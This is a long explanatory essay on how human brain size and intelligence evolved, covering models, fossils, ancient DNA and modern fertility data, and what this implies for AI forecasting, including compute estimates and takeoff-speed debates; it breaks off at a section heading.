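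For human-sized brains to evolve in the model, even skilled adults also had to gain a good deal from learning more. If most of the benefit came from the first few skills, brains stayed smaller. González-Forero and Gardner suggested that culture could have made this possible, because a group that accumulates knowledge always has more to teach. The model doesn't include culture as such, so this is an interpretation of its result.

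Matching the fossils is also weaker evidence than it seems. The model has 26 adjustable quantities. Researchers estimated 12 of them from data, but chose the mix of challenges that best matched each species' adult brain and body. They adjusted others by hand until growth from birth to adulthood roughly matched that of living people. The 60–30–10 mix would therefore explain human brain size if the model were right, but nobody has measured how human ancestors spent their time.

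González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, then followed the same model generation by generation to see what selection was acting on. Adult brains grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg. Yet in the model a woman's chance of surviving each year is fixed, and the number of children she has depends only on her follicles. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and on nothing else. In simplified form:

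change in brain size = sum over all ages of (genetic link between brain size and follicles at that age × strength of selection for follicles at that age)

The genetic link is a covariance, which is positive if mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase follicles. Suppose that selection for follicles acts at only one age, with a strength of 0.2. Brain size then rises by 0.02 if the link is 0.1, stays the same if it is zero, and falls by 0.02 if it is −0.1. In the model, growing a larger brain reduced a woman's follicles when she was young and increased them later, and the later increase caused larger brains to evolve. Hard conditions and lasting returns to learning produced this positive link.

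Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called such by-products *spandrels*, after the spaces between arches in a building. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles conclude that human brain size is a spandrel in the model. Some genetic findings fit the idea. For example, many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis, although that could have other explanations.

"By-product" can mislead here. The silver that Price's prospector collected along with his gold did not help him find gold, but in the model a woman with more skill gets more food, which lets her grow more follicles. González-Forero also calculated each trait's total effect on reproduction, including its effects through other traits. More skill helped throughout, while a larger brain usually helped at first and did slight harm once brains had reached human size. Selection thus favoured cleverness in the ordinary sense that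 clever women had more children. It did not act on brains directly because the model assumes that only follicles determine fertility. A model in which clever women also survived better would include direct selection for cleverness.

More importantly, selection always favoured more follicles, but different conditions led to brains as large as those of *Australopithecus*, *Homo erectus* or modern humans. If the ancestors began with small bodies, the brain could even disappear. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection favoured intelligence itself. Intelligence grew in the human lineage because a larger brain happened to help our ancestors have more children in their circumstances.

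The model shows how human brains could have evolved, but González-Forero does not claim that they evolved this way. It includes only women and assumes they reproduce without men. Brain size reaches that of *Homo heidelbergensis* too early, and it swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g during the evolution toward *Homo habilis*, unlike in the fossil record. An earlier analysis concluded instead that selection must have acted directly on brain size, but it assumed that selection on other traits did not matter and that the genetic links between traits stayed constant.

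### Did brains shrink in the last 10,000 years?

Upper Palaeolithic people seem to have had larger brains than people today. According to *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities*, average brain volume has fallen by about 10%, or 100 to 150 ml, in the last 10,000 years. *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that the accompanying decrease in body size would explain only part of this fall. A drop of one standard deviation in 10,000 years would be about 17 times as fast as the rise in Gingerich's last phase.

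In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues used measurements of 987 skulls to find when the trend in brain size changed. They estimated that the decrease began about 3,000 years ago, when complex societies were spreading. Drawing on research on ant brains, they proposed that once a group shares its knowledge and decisions, each member can manage with a smaller brain. This would reverse the cultural explanation, since stored knowledge would replace individual ability instead of making it more useful.

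Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, rejected the finding that human brains shrank during the Holocene. According to UNLV, Villmoare's university, more than half of the 987 skulls came from the last 100 years of a 9.8-million-year span. Only 23 came from the period that mattered most, and these were from places as far apart as England, China, Mali and Algeria, where farming and complex societies arose at different times. In Liverpool John Moores University's *Study dismisses hypothesized reduction in modern human brain size*, the researchers say they found no reduction in any period since the origin of our species.

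Twenty-three skulls from one population would probably be enough to detect a fall of 100 ml, since chance would shift their average by only about 25 ml. But these skulls come from several continents, where the change would have happened at different times, so the date of 3,000 years ago looks weak. An older, slower decrease is harder to rule out. The gap between the Upper Palaeolithic average and today's is too large to be chance alone, but the 29 surviving skulls might include too many men or large-bodied people. Even a real fall would be weak evidence about intelligence, given what *Homo floresiensis* did with a 430 ml brain.

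### What ancient DNA adds

DNA from old skeletons allows a more direct test of recent selection. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of living people to find which genetic variants are slightly more common among those with, for example, higher intelligence-test scores. They then add up the small effects of a person's variants to get a polygenic score. Comparing the scores of people who lived at different times can show whether the variants became more common.

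Migration complicates this, because a region's average score changes when newcomers with a different mix of variants settle there, even if everyone has the same number of children. Height is the standard cautionary example. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* attributed height differences between northern and southern Europe to differing amounts of ancestry from steppe herders rather than to selection. In *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019) also found a weaker sign of selection on height when they used data from a large British health study.

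The largest study so far is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), led by the geneticist David Reich. It used DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. For each genetic variant, the researchers tested whether knowing when a person lived helped predict how common the variant was, after allowing for how closely everyone was related. They counted a steady trend across places and centuries as selection if relatedness could not explain it. When they tested height without correcting for relatedness, they found an enormous trend, which vanished with the correction.

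Researchers found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome, and many of the clearest cases concerned immunity and infection. But they attributed only about 2% of the changes in the frequency of genetic variants to selection in a constant direction, and the rest to genetic drift and selection that changed direction.

The polygenic score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, while the scores for household income and years of schooling rose by 1.12 and 0.63. Most of the change happened before about 2,000 years ago. It came from so many variants that researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before the trends disappeared. Assuming 29 years per generation, the intelligence score rose by only about 0.002 standard deviations per generation.

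Akbari and colleagues checked the schooling result in two ways. They recalculated it with effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry is unconnected to the migrations of ancient Europe, and the trend remained. They also used effects from studies that compare relatives, which remove most differences between families and populations. The trend remained, but the evidence for it was marginal, with about a 2 to 3% chance of a result that strong if there had been no selection. It is therefore fairly likely that selection favoured these variants, but less clear how strongly.

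Nobody knows which effect of the variants made them more common in prehistoric people, who had no schools or intelligence tests. Variants that go with higher test scores today overlap heavily with those that go with lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection might have acted on metabolism and made the test-score variants more common as a side effect. The study found no trend for brain volume, which is some evidence against a large genetic decrease over the same period, though the score for brain volume may be too crude to show one.

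Smaller studies disagree about the earlier period. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* found that a score for general cognition rose among 3,244 West Eurasians who lived up to about 19,000 years ago. But *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* found that scores for cognitive traits stayed level or fell slightly between the Early Upper Palaeolithic and the start of farming. Reich told The Debrief that ancient DNA cannot reach the most important period in human evolution, one to two million years ago. He also does not know whether East Asia, East Africa or the Americas will show similar patterns.

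### The breeder's equation

Selection among living people raises a different question: if people with lower test scores have more children, how fast does the average fall? Plant and animal breeders have long used a simple formula for this:

R = h²S

S is the average of the parents, counting each parent once for every child, minus the average of their whole generation. R is the resulting change in the average from that generation to the next. h² is heritability, which here means the share of S that shows up in the children.

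Suppose heritability is 0.5 and parents score, on average, 1 point below their generation. Then R = 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so the children's generation averages half a point lower than their parents' generation. The children don't inherit the full 1-point gap because part of it came from luck and circumstances that their parents did not pass on.

The formula is a special case of the Price equation. The selection part is S, or −1, and the transmission part is +0.5, because children score on average half a point higher than their parents. The sum is −0.5.

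The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how much selection was needed to produce the brain growth in the fossil record. If brains grew by 500 ml in 690,000 years, with 25 years to a generation, they grew by about 0.018 ml per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the parents in each generation needed brains only 0.036 ml larger than average, which is less than a drop of water. Selection that weak would be undetectable in a single generation.

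The formula assumes that children grow up in the same conditions as their parents. It also assumes that the trait itself affects how many children people have, or at least that no other genetic factor complicates the link between the two. Data from Iceland show how this second assumption can fail.

### Iceland and Britain

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, combined DNA data with Iceland's unusually complete family records. In a sample of 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, each additional standard deviation in the polygenic score for schooling was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Women averaged 2.84 children and men 2.73.

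The Price equation turns these numbers into a rate of change. For women, dividing −0.084 by 2.84 gives −0.030. Mothers supply half of a child's genes, so they contribute −0.015 standard deviations per generation. Fathers contribute about −0.010, for a total of −0.025. People with higher scores also have children later, which slows the spread of their genes a little more. Accounting for this, Kong and colleagues estimated that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade.

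The difference in number of children came from early births. When the researchers excluded births to women aged 21 or younger, the score no longer predicted how many children a woman had. After 30, women with higher scores made up for having fewer children in their twenties, but not for having fewer before 22.

Education explained only part of the effect. Among women with equal schooling, those with higher genetic scores for schooling still had fewer children. Men with more schooling had slightly more children, if anything, while men with higher genetic scores had fewer. Applying the breeder's equation to men's actual schooling would therefore have given the wrong direction of selection. Kong and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure this sort of selection directly from genes.

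Among 1,577 Icelanders who took a test, each standard deviation of the score went with 3.8 IQ points, so a fall of 0.010 per decade amounts to 0.038 points per decade. But the score accounted for only 3.74% of the variation in schooling, and genes as a whole probably account for more. Kong and colleagues extrapolated to 0.30 points per decade by assuming that the true share is 30% and that the unmeasured variants affect IQ and fertility much as the measured ones do. They could test these assumptions only in part. Over a 29-year generation, the measured and extrapolated rates give losses of about 0.1 and 0.9 points, and the half-point in the worked example lies between them.

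The pattern in Britain is similar but varies more between groups. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people in UK Biobank, the British health study. Scores that predicted more education, higher earnings and better health mostly predicted fewer children. Volunteers for the study are healthier and better educated than average, and correcting for that increased the effects by 48% on average, though they remained small. Several average scores shifted by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, and emigration or differences in who volunteered might account for some of that.

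The effects were much stronger among people who had low incomes, had little education or did not live with a partner. For the typical score, the effect was about seven times as large in the lowest income group as in the highest. Among women who had their first child at 22 or later, the effects reversed direction. That fits the Icelandic result that the whole effect came from births before 22.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with the economics of having children. People who can earn more can better afford children but lose more pay for each hour spent looking after them. At low incomes the lost pay seems to matter more, and at higher incomes the two effects roughly balance. If that is right, the direction of selection depends on wages, childcare and the age at which people have families, and it could change within a generation. Their data cover only people born before 1970. Countries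 also differ. According to *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, selection on schooling in Estonia ran in opposite directions in men and women, as it did in several Nordic populations.

### What a polygenic score measures

A score for schooling is an imperfect measure of intelligence. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* puts the genetic correlation between schooling and intelligence above 0.70, where 1 would mean that the same variants affected both in the same proportions. That is high, but it leaves considerable room for other influences on schooling. Kong and colleagues suspect that their score also captures a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards, which would affect when people have children.

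Scores also reflect the effects of family and social position. Parents who have variants that go with long schooling may read more to their children or live near better schools. Their child then does well partly because of the home, but ordinary surveys count the whole advantage as an effect of the child's genes. If families of different ancestry also differ in wealth, the score will reflect some of that too. Studies of relatives separate these effects better, but they are smaller and less precise, which is one reason the ancient schooling trend became so much weaker when Akbari and colleagues used them.

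Polygenic scores also lose accuracy between populations for a technical reason. Most of the variants in a score have no effect themselves. They serve as markers because people tend to inherit them together with a nearby variant that does. In a population with a different history, the same marker may sit next to a different variant, so the score predicts less well. Within Europe the loss can be small. *Genetic effects on educational attainment in Hungary* found that scores from international surveys predicted schooling almost as well in Hungary as in England. They may have predicted it slightly better for Hungarians who finished school after the fall of Communism, so a score's meaning can change even within one country as society changes. A difference in average scores between continents, or between living people and hunter-gatherers, is not a measured difference in intelligence.

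### Test scores and knowledge have risen much faster

Average IQ scores rose by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, according to an analysis that Kong and colleagues cite. That is 3 points a decade, ten times the genetic decline they extrapolated and in the opposite direction. Researchers call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. Natural selection could change a population's average that fast only if people had enormously different numbers of children, so most researchers credit schooling, health, smaller families and more practice in abstract thinking. In some countries the rise has stopped or reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found both the rise and the later fall among brothers from the same Norwegian families, which suggests that changes in the environment caused them, not differences in how many children families had.

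In the Price equation, a change of this kind belongs to the transmission part. In the worked example, selection lowers the average by half a point per generation. If better conditions also add 3 points a decade for 30 years, the average still rises by 8.5 points. ZME Science quotes a similar point from Kári Stefánsson, whose company deCODE carried out the Icelandic study. He said that education levels in Iceland kept rising while the genetic score fell, because people control the school system in which the genes have their effects.

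The prehistoric gain also seems slow beside the Flynn effect. If one standard deviation of Akbari and colleagues' schooling score had corresponded to the 3.8 IQ points that Kong and colleagues measured in Iceland, the rise of 0.63 standard deviations would amount to about 2.4 points in 10,000 years, less than the Flynn effect added in one decade. Multiplying by eight, as in the Icelandic extrapolation, gives about 19 points, which the Flynn effect would take a little more than 60 years to add. Nobody can check either figure, because the score may have measured something quite different in people who never went to school.

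Knowledge has grown faster still. The people of the Upper Palaeolithic had brains at least as large as today's, but no writing, numerals or metal tools. Almost every ability people have gained since then, from smelting copper to proving theorems, came from discoveries that they passed on by teaching and, later, in writing. A child can learn in a few years what took many generations to work out, and can learn it from people who are not relatives. Culture can also undergo selection, since some ideas and techniques get copied more than others, but they spread without anyone needing to have children.

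## What human evolution can show about building machine intelligence

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight and, if González-Forero's model is right, without acting on it directly. Some writers conclude that engineers, who have foresight, must be able to build intelligence too. Others use evolution to estimate how much computation this might take, or cite the short evolutionary step from ape to human as a sign that machine ability could increase suddenly.

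### Can engineers do what evolution did?

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued from existence in the 1970s. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought intelligent animals gave the same assurance about AI. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in steps:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
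2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

By AI he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he meant within centuries. A disaster or a decision not to build AI could prevent it. He defended the second premise by arguing that people have some forethought and evolution had none, so people should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

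Someone could accept that people evolved and still reject the second premise, because evolution might have needed supernatural help, a history too complicated to reproduce, or enormous luck. Chalmers replied by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must then reject the first premise instead. The change clarifies where people disagree but gives no evidence about how lucky evolution was.

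According to the *Introduction* to a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, the philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as they like, and thought the evolutionary argument failed. His objection would matter if thinking depended on such fine detail. Even then, Chalmers had noted, engineers could build an AI that was not an ordinary computer and used the same processes as the brain.

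*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) shows that the second premise combines two claims. One is that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it would arise on most planets with life. The other is that a problem that is non-hard for evolution would not be extremely difficult for engineers. Evidence for the claim about engineers has to come from what engineers can do, so someone who was confident enough in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument.

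### Why our own existence is weak evidence

We cannot easily judge whether human intelligence was hard to evolve, because only beings on planets where intelligence evolved can ask the question. Even if intelligence evolved on just one in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilisation would still find that evolution had produced its ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Because of it, our existence alone may not show whether intelligence evolves easily or only by extreme luck.

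How much human evolution can show about building machine intelligence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose a fair coin is flipped to decide how many people will exist, ten if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group that exists. She was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails. Heads therefore has a probability of 100/101. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, that a person's existence is evidence that many people exist. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she learns her room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

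The two approaches give very different results when applied to evolution. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, it becomes about 10^1000 times as likely that intelligence evolves easily as that it evolved through luck, because easy evolution would create so many more observers like us. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to settling a biological question this way. Under the same assumption, anyone who thought there was any chance that infinitely many observers exist would also become certain that they do.

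With self-sampling alone, our existence is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, but other facts are. Crows, elephants and octopuses evolved complex learning separately from humans, and we would exist whether or not they had. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation, the use of echoes to find objects. Suppose it is equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Similarly, complex learning in crows and octopuses is evidence against the idea that evolution needed great luck to get from simple nervous systems to complex ones.

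Luck could still have mattered early or late in the evolution of intelligence. The common ancestor of all these animals already had nerve cells, and may also have had some less obvious feature that made intelligence possible later. For example, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a common ancestor. No other living species has reached human ability, but this is weak evidence that the later steps were difficult, since the first species to get there may keep others from doing so. Still, crows might have a kind of brain that could never develop into anything like ours, just as early chess programs beat people at chess without being a step towards other skills.

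The physicist Brandon Carter tried to learn more from the timing of human evolution. He supposed that intelligence required several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the few planets that complete *n* such steps during a habitable period *T*, the share that finish by time *t* is about (*t*/*T*)^*n*. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce people and might have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion, so *t*/*T* is 4.5/5.6, or about 0.8. With seven hard steps, about one successful planet in five would have finished as early as Earth did. With 20 steps it would be about one in 80, and with 100 it would be fewer than one in a billion. Earth's history therefore probably did not include dozens of hard steps.

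On planets where intelligent life evolves, the hard steps should be spread randomly through history. If there were seven and the last has just finished, the chance that one of the other six fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. But the model limits only the number of steps, not how hard each was. Carter concluded that intelligent life was probably rare, because if it normally took much less than four billion years to evolve, people should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history.

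The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that a step evolution took only by luck could be easy for engineers. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, because half a wheel is of little use to an animal, but people make wheels easily. Engineers can also study existing brains, which evolution could not do.

This is the best reply to the observer objection, but accepting it means giving up part of the original argument. If engineers can easily do what was hard for evolution, they could also struggle with what was easy for it. Evidence from machines is now more useful than either consideration. AI models do many kinds of intellectual work as well as skilled people do, which shows what engineers can build much more directly than the history of life does.

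### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom also examined a more literal plan, in which engineers rerun evolution on a computer. The programs Tierra and Avida did this on a tiny scale. To get human intelligence this way, engineers would need enough computing power to repeat the relevant part of evolution in a reasonable time.

Testing a candidate brain means running it, so Shulman and Bostrom estimated how many neurons are alive at any one time. There are about 10^19 living insects, and if each had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they would have 10^24 in total. Shulman and Bostrom raised this to 10^25 to cover other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations in a simple simulation and around ten billion in the most detailed ones, while the crudest, which treat groups of neurons together, may take only one.

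They concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16, and they thought another century of improvement in computer chips would not close the gap. The low end should probably be higher, because even at one operation per neuron per second, running 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than in life takes 10^34 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^41 operations over the year.

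Ajeya Cotra reached nearly the same total in a 2020 draft report forecasting when AI would transform the economy. She treated computation as the main bottleneck in AI progress, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. She estimated that about 10^16 seconds, or 300 million years, passed between the first animals with neurons and the first humans. If all the brains alive at any moment together performed 10^25 operations per second, the total is 10^41 operations.

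Training an AI model takes far less computation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The table also includes a rough range for one person's brain. The lower end assumes 10^11 neurons at 1,000 operations per second each, and the upper end uses Yudkowsky's estimate of 10^16 operations per second for the whole brain.

| Process | Total operations |
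|---|---|
| One human brain over 30 years | 10^23 to 10^25 |
| Training GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2 × 10^25 |
| Evolution since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Evolution over a billion years, from the crudest to the most detailed neuron model | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |

Training GPT-4 therefore took over 10^15 times fewer operations than Cotra's estimate for evolution. On these figures, its total was much closer to the number of operations one brain performs in 30 years. Even a training run 1,000 times larger would use less than a trillionth of Cotra's total. Engineers did not have to repeat evolution's work to build very capable machines. Cotra had already treated 10^41 as an upper limit and thought the real requirement was probably many orders of magnitude lower. She also allowed for better methods to reduce the upper limit about 100,000-fold by 2100.

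Most of evolution's computation had little to do with producing intelligence, so the gap does not mean that engineers are 10^15 times better at this than natural selection. Before farming, all the people alive had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, less than a millionth of the total of 10^25. Animals also evolved better immune systems, died of mutations that had already killed many others, and adapted to places where a bigger brain was no use. Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers could easily avoid such waste, but they could not tell whether this would save five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude.

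AI models also start from what evolution and culture have already produced, because they learn from text that was written by people with evolved brains and that records thousands of years of discoveries. A student can learn in a week a proof that took mathematicians a century to find, but that does not make the student a faster mathematician. The training figure also leaves out the experiments that came before the final run and the thinking of the researchers who designed it.

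The estimates for evolution might also be too low. They count only the neurons, but a simulation would have to include the animals' bodies and environment in some form. If intelligence needed enormous luck to evolve, engineers would have to simulate many planets to produce it reliably. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) reviewed objections to Cotra's figure and proposed a different method based on thermodynamics, the physics of energy and heat. Nobody has been able to check either method's answer, because computers have not rerun evolution.

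### From ape to human in a few million years

Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar layout, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. Some writers infer that a small improvement could also take machines from modest to extraordinary ability, which is called a "fast takeoff".

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of the argument. He reasoned in four steps:

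1. Human ability rose greatly although brain size rose only about fourfold.
2. The fossil record gives no sign that each improvement took selection much longer than the one before.
3. Engineers with foresight should find improvements at least as easily as selection did.
4. So machine ability could also keep rising without each step becoming much harder, and it could rise faster still once machines began to improve themselves.

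He defended the second step by pointing out that human ancestors evolved larger brains. If extra intelligence had brought less and less benefit, a mutation that let a brain do the same work with less energy would have led to smaller brains, because more thinking would have been of little use. He concluded that better-organised brains must have made it more worthwhile to grow bigger ones.

He also used the mathematics of how mutations spread. In a population of *N*, a mutation that increases fitness by a small fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to every member, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations if it does. With *s* = 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is about 875 generations. If the advantage falls to 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If each new improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller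 advantage than the last, evolution would have almost stopped.

This argument shows that the mutations helped people have more children, but not how much they added to ability. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, a slight edge in cleverness can bring a large advantage if everyone prefers the cleverest mate. The same could happen in an arms race between rivals. An engineer would gain no such advantage from a slight improvement.

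He also pointed out that if later improvements were much harder, other species should almost have caught up with humans. But he compared humans with living apes. Neanderthals, whose brains grew larger in a separate lineage, did almost catch up.

The record of brain size is a poor measure of how hard larger brains were to design. Gingerich's estimates showed that brains could have grown far faster than they did, so the pace must have depended mostly on when larger brains were useful.

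The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related objection in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argued that chimpanzees are selected only weakly for making technology, doing science or passing on knowledge. This weak selection was enough for humans to evolve eventually, but it left easy improvements unmade. Once these abilities began to help individuals have more children, they could improve very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make systems useful from the start, so they should find the easy improvements early. Christiano therefore expected AI to progress more gradually.

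The objection is strong if developers know which abilities to aim for, but they may not. They usually measure progress by benchmark scores, so an ability that no benchmark tests could remain poor for years and then improve suddenly when someone starts training for it. This is less likely when many companies are trying different things, but it is still possible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself thought there was about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

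### A jump in what people could pass on

Another reply is that the jump came mainly from culture, which lets a person build on what millions of others have learned. If so, comparing a modern engineer with a chimpanzee greatly exaggerates how much the brain changed. Young children are better than chimpanzees at learning from others, which supports this view.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than the genome. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI ability suddenly becomes much broader and people's methods of controlling it fail. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments per generation, while evolution makes one. Even if just one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast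 as the genome. Before culture, nearly everything an individual learned was lost at death.

On this account, ability rose suddenly because evolution had been wasting a huge amount of learning, and culture began to save a little of it. Pope argued that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computation into a few large training runs and keep the result. Even if each new model could reuse all the computation used for its predecessors, the gain would be modest, because each model uses several times as much as the last.

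Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument from culture. He accepted that learning to share knowledge might be a threshold that a species crosses only once. But he thought it unlikely that humans had already got most of the benefit, and suggested they might be only 1% past the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and years of schooling, while an AI could copy a complete skill exactly.

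Developers may also be losing more of what models learn than Pope allowed. An AI model can use new information that a person gives it during a conversation, but its parameters do not normally change, so it keeps nothing unless developers save the conversation and train on it later. If they found a cheap way to keep much more of what models learn in use, progress could speed up. A gain anything like 100,000-fold is doubtful, though, because models learn most of what they know in training, and developers already keep that.

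Pope objected to using human evolution as evidence for a fast takeoff, but he thought one could happen if AI systems began to do more AI research than people do, or if they gathered their own training data in fields such as biology. His objection seems right about the size and suddenness of the human jump, since machines already routinely copy and share knowledge. Human evolution still shows that a modest change in brains can matter a great deal under the right conditions.

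### What corresponds to evolution in machine learning

Both sides of this dispute compare evolution to some part of AI development, but they disagree about which part. Evolution may correspond to the training run, because it changed the human genome step by step until it produced a brain, just as gradient descent changes a model's numbers until it produces a capable model. Or it may correspond to the work of the engineers who invent the training method.

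Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argued for the engineers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes matched the parts like this:

| In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|
| Genome | The program code that engineers write for training and running the system |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
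| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

In Byrnes's scheme, engineers take evolution's place. He noted that people already work this way in other fields. The Wright brothers, for example, took ideas from soaring birds but designed their aeroplanes themselves rather than evolving them.

He also argued that automatic search is better at some jobs than others. A program that recognises lorries in photographs needs more details about the world than anyone could write by hand, and each run takes so little computing that a computer can run it millions of times while searching for a good version. A method of learning depends on a few simple principles, so people can work it out. Searching for one automatically takes a lot of computing, because testing each candidate means letting it learn for a long time.

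The size of the genome supports this scheme. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, and would fit in less than 800 megabytes. An adult brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons, or more than 30,000 for every letter. The genome cannot list how strong each connection should be, so it must mostly contain rules for building a brain that learns. A model with a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about 2,500 times as much as the genome. Its numbers look much more like the connections than the genes.

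The comparison between evolution and building AI is not exact. Many animals have complex abilities soon after birth, and a foal can walk within hours, so the genome must supply more than a general way of learning. An AI model starts training with random numbers and usually no abilities, so training has to do some of what evolution did for animals as well as what an animal does by learning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this point in an October 2025 interview, when he described pretraining as a crude kind of evolution that gives a model its starting point.

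Present AI models also fit the evolution analogy better than Byrnes expected. He thought AGI was unlikely to come from people running an automatic search that does most of the design and produces a system they don't understand, which then works on its own. The leading models of 2026 come close to this. Gradient descent produces most of their inner workings, researchers understand only part of those workings, and the finished models answer questions without further training. They can also learn a new task from a few examples in a conversation, an ability nobody programmed in. Byrnes had noticed the beginnings of this in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, but doubted that it was the right kind of learning for AGI. He was right, though, that people would still invent the training method.

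Both versions of the analogy are also affected by a difference in goals. Engineers choose an error for gradient descent to reduce, but evolution has no goals, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out. Which variants are fittest changes with their surroundings and rivals. A training run can therefore push steadily towards one kind of ability, which natural selection seldom does.

If evolution corresponds to a training run, the step from ape to human suggests that ability might leap partway through training, as it did late in human evolution. If the genome corresponds to the code, the step was more like training a model three or four times as large, with slightly better code and then far better data from culture. Developers have tried larger models and better code many times. Pope cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which states that the company reliably predicted some aspects of its performance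 from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. That is evidence against a sudden leap from size alone, at least for the abilities that OpenAI measured.

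## Whether training a model is a form of selection

An ordinary training run keeps one model and adjusts it, whereas selection requires variants that leave different numbers of copies. People often describe the training of an AI model as evolution because gradient descent and natural selection both improve things in small steps with no plan of the finished product.

### One model adjusted or many variants tested

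Suppose a model contains a single number, x, and its error is (x − 3)². At x = 0 the error is 9. Gradient descent computes the slope of the error, −6, multiplies it by a step size that the engineer has chosen, and subtracts the result from x. With a step size of 0.1, x becomes 0.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Selection could reach the same point without computing a slope if the engineer made five copies of the model with x set to −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, measured the error of each, and copied only the best one.

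Large models contain billions or trillions of numbers. A method called backpropagation computes the slope of the error with respect to each one, all at once, and this takes only a few times as much work as measuring it.

| | Gradient descent | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The numbers inside one model | The mix of variants in a population |
| Where improvements come from | A computed direction | Trying variants and seeing which do better |
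| How improvements last | The same model continues in its adjusted form | Better variants leave more copies |
| When change stops | The slope reaches zero | The variants no longer differ in ways that affect copying |

In the Price equation, a training step falls entirely under the transmission term. One model becomes one slightly different model, so there is no variation among models and the covariance term, which represents selection, is zero. By this strict test, ordinary gradient descent is not selection.

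Suppose a small change to a model would make people more likely to copy it but would not affect its training error. Selection among copies would favour that change, but gradient descent would have no tendency to make it.

### Behaviours that spread like strains of bacteria

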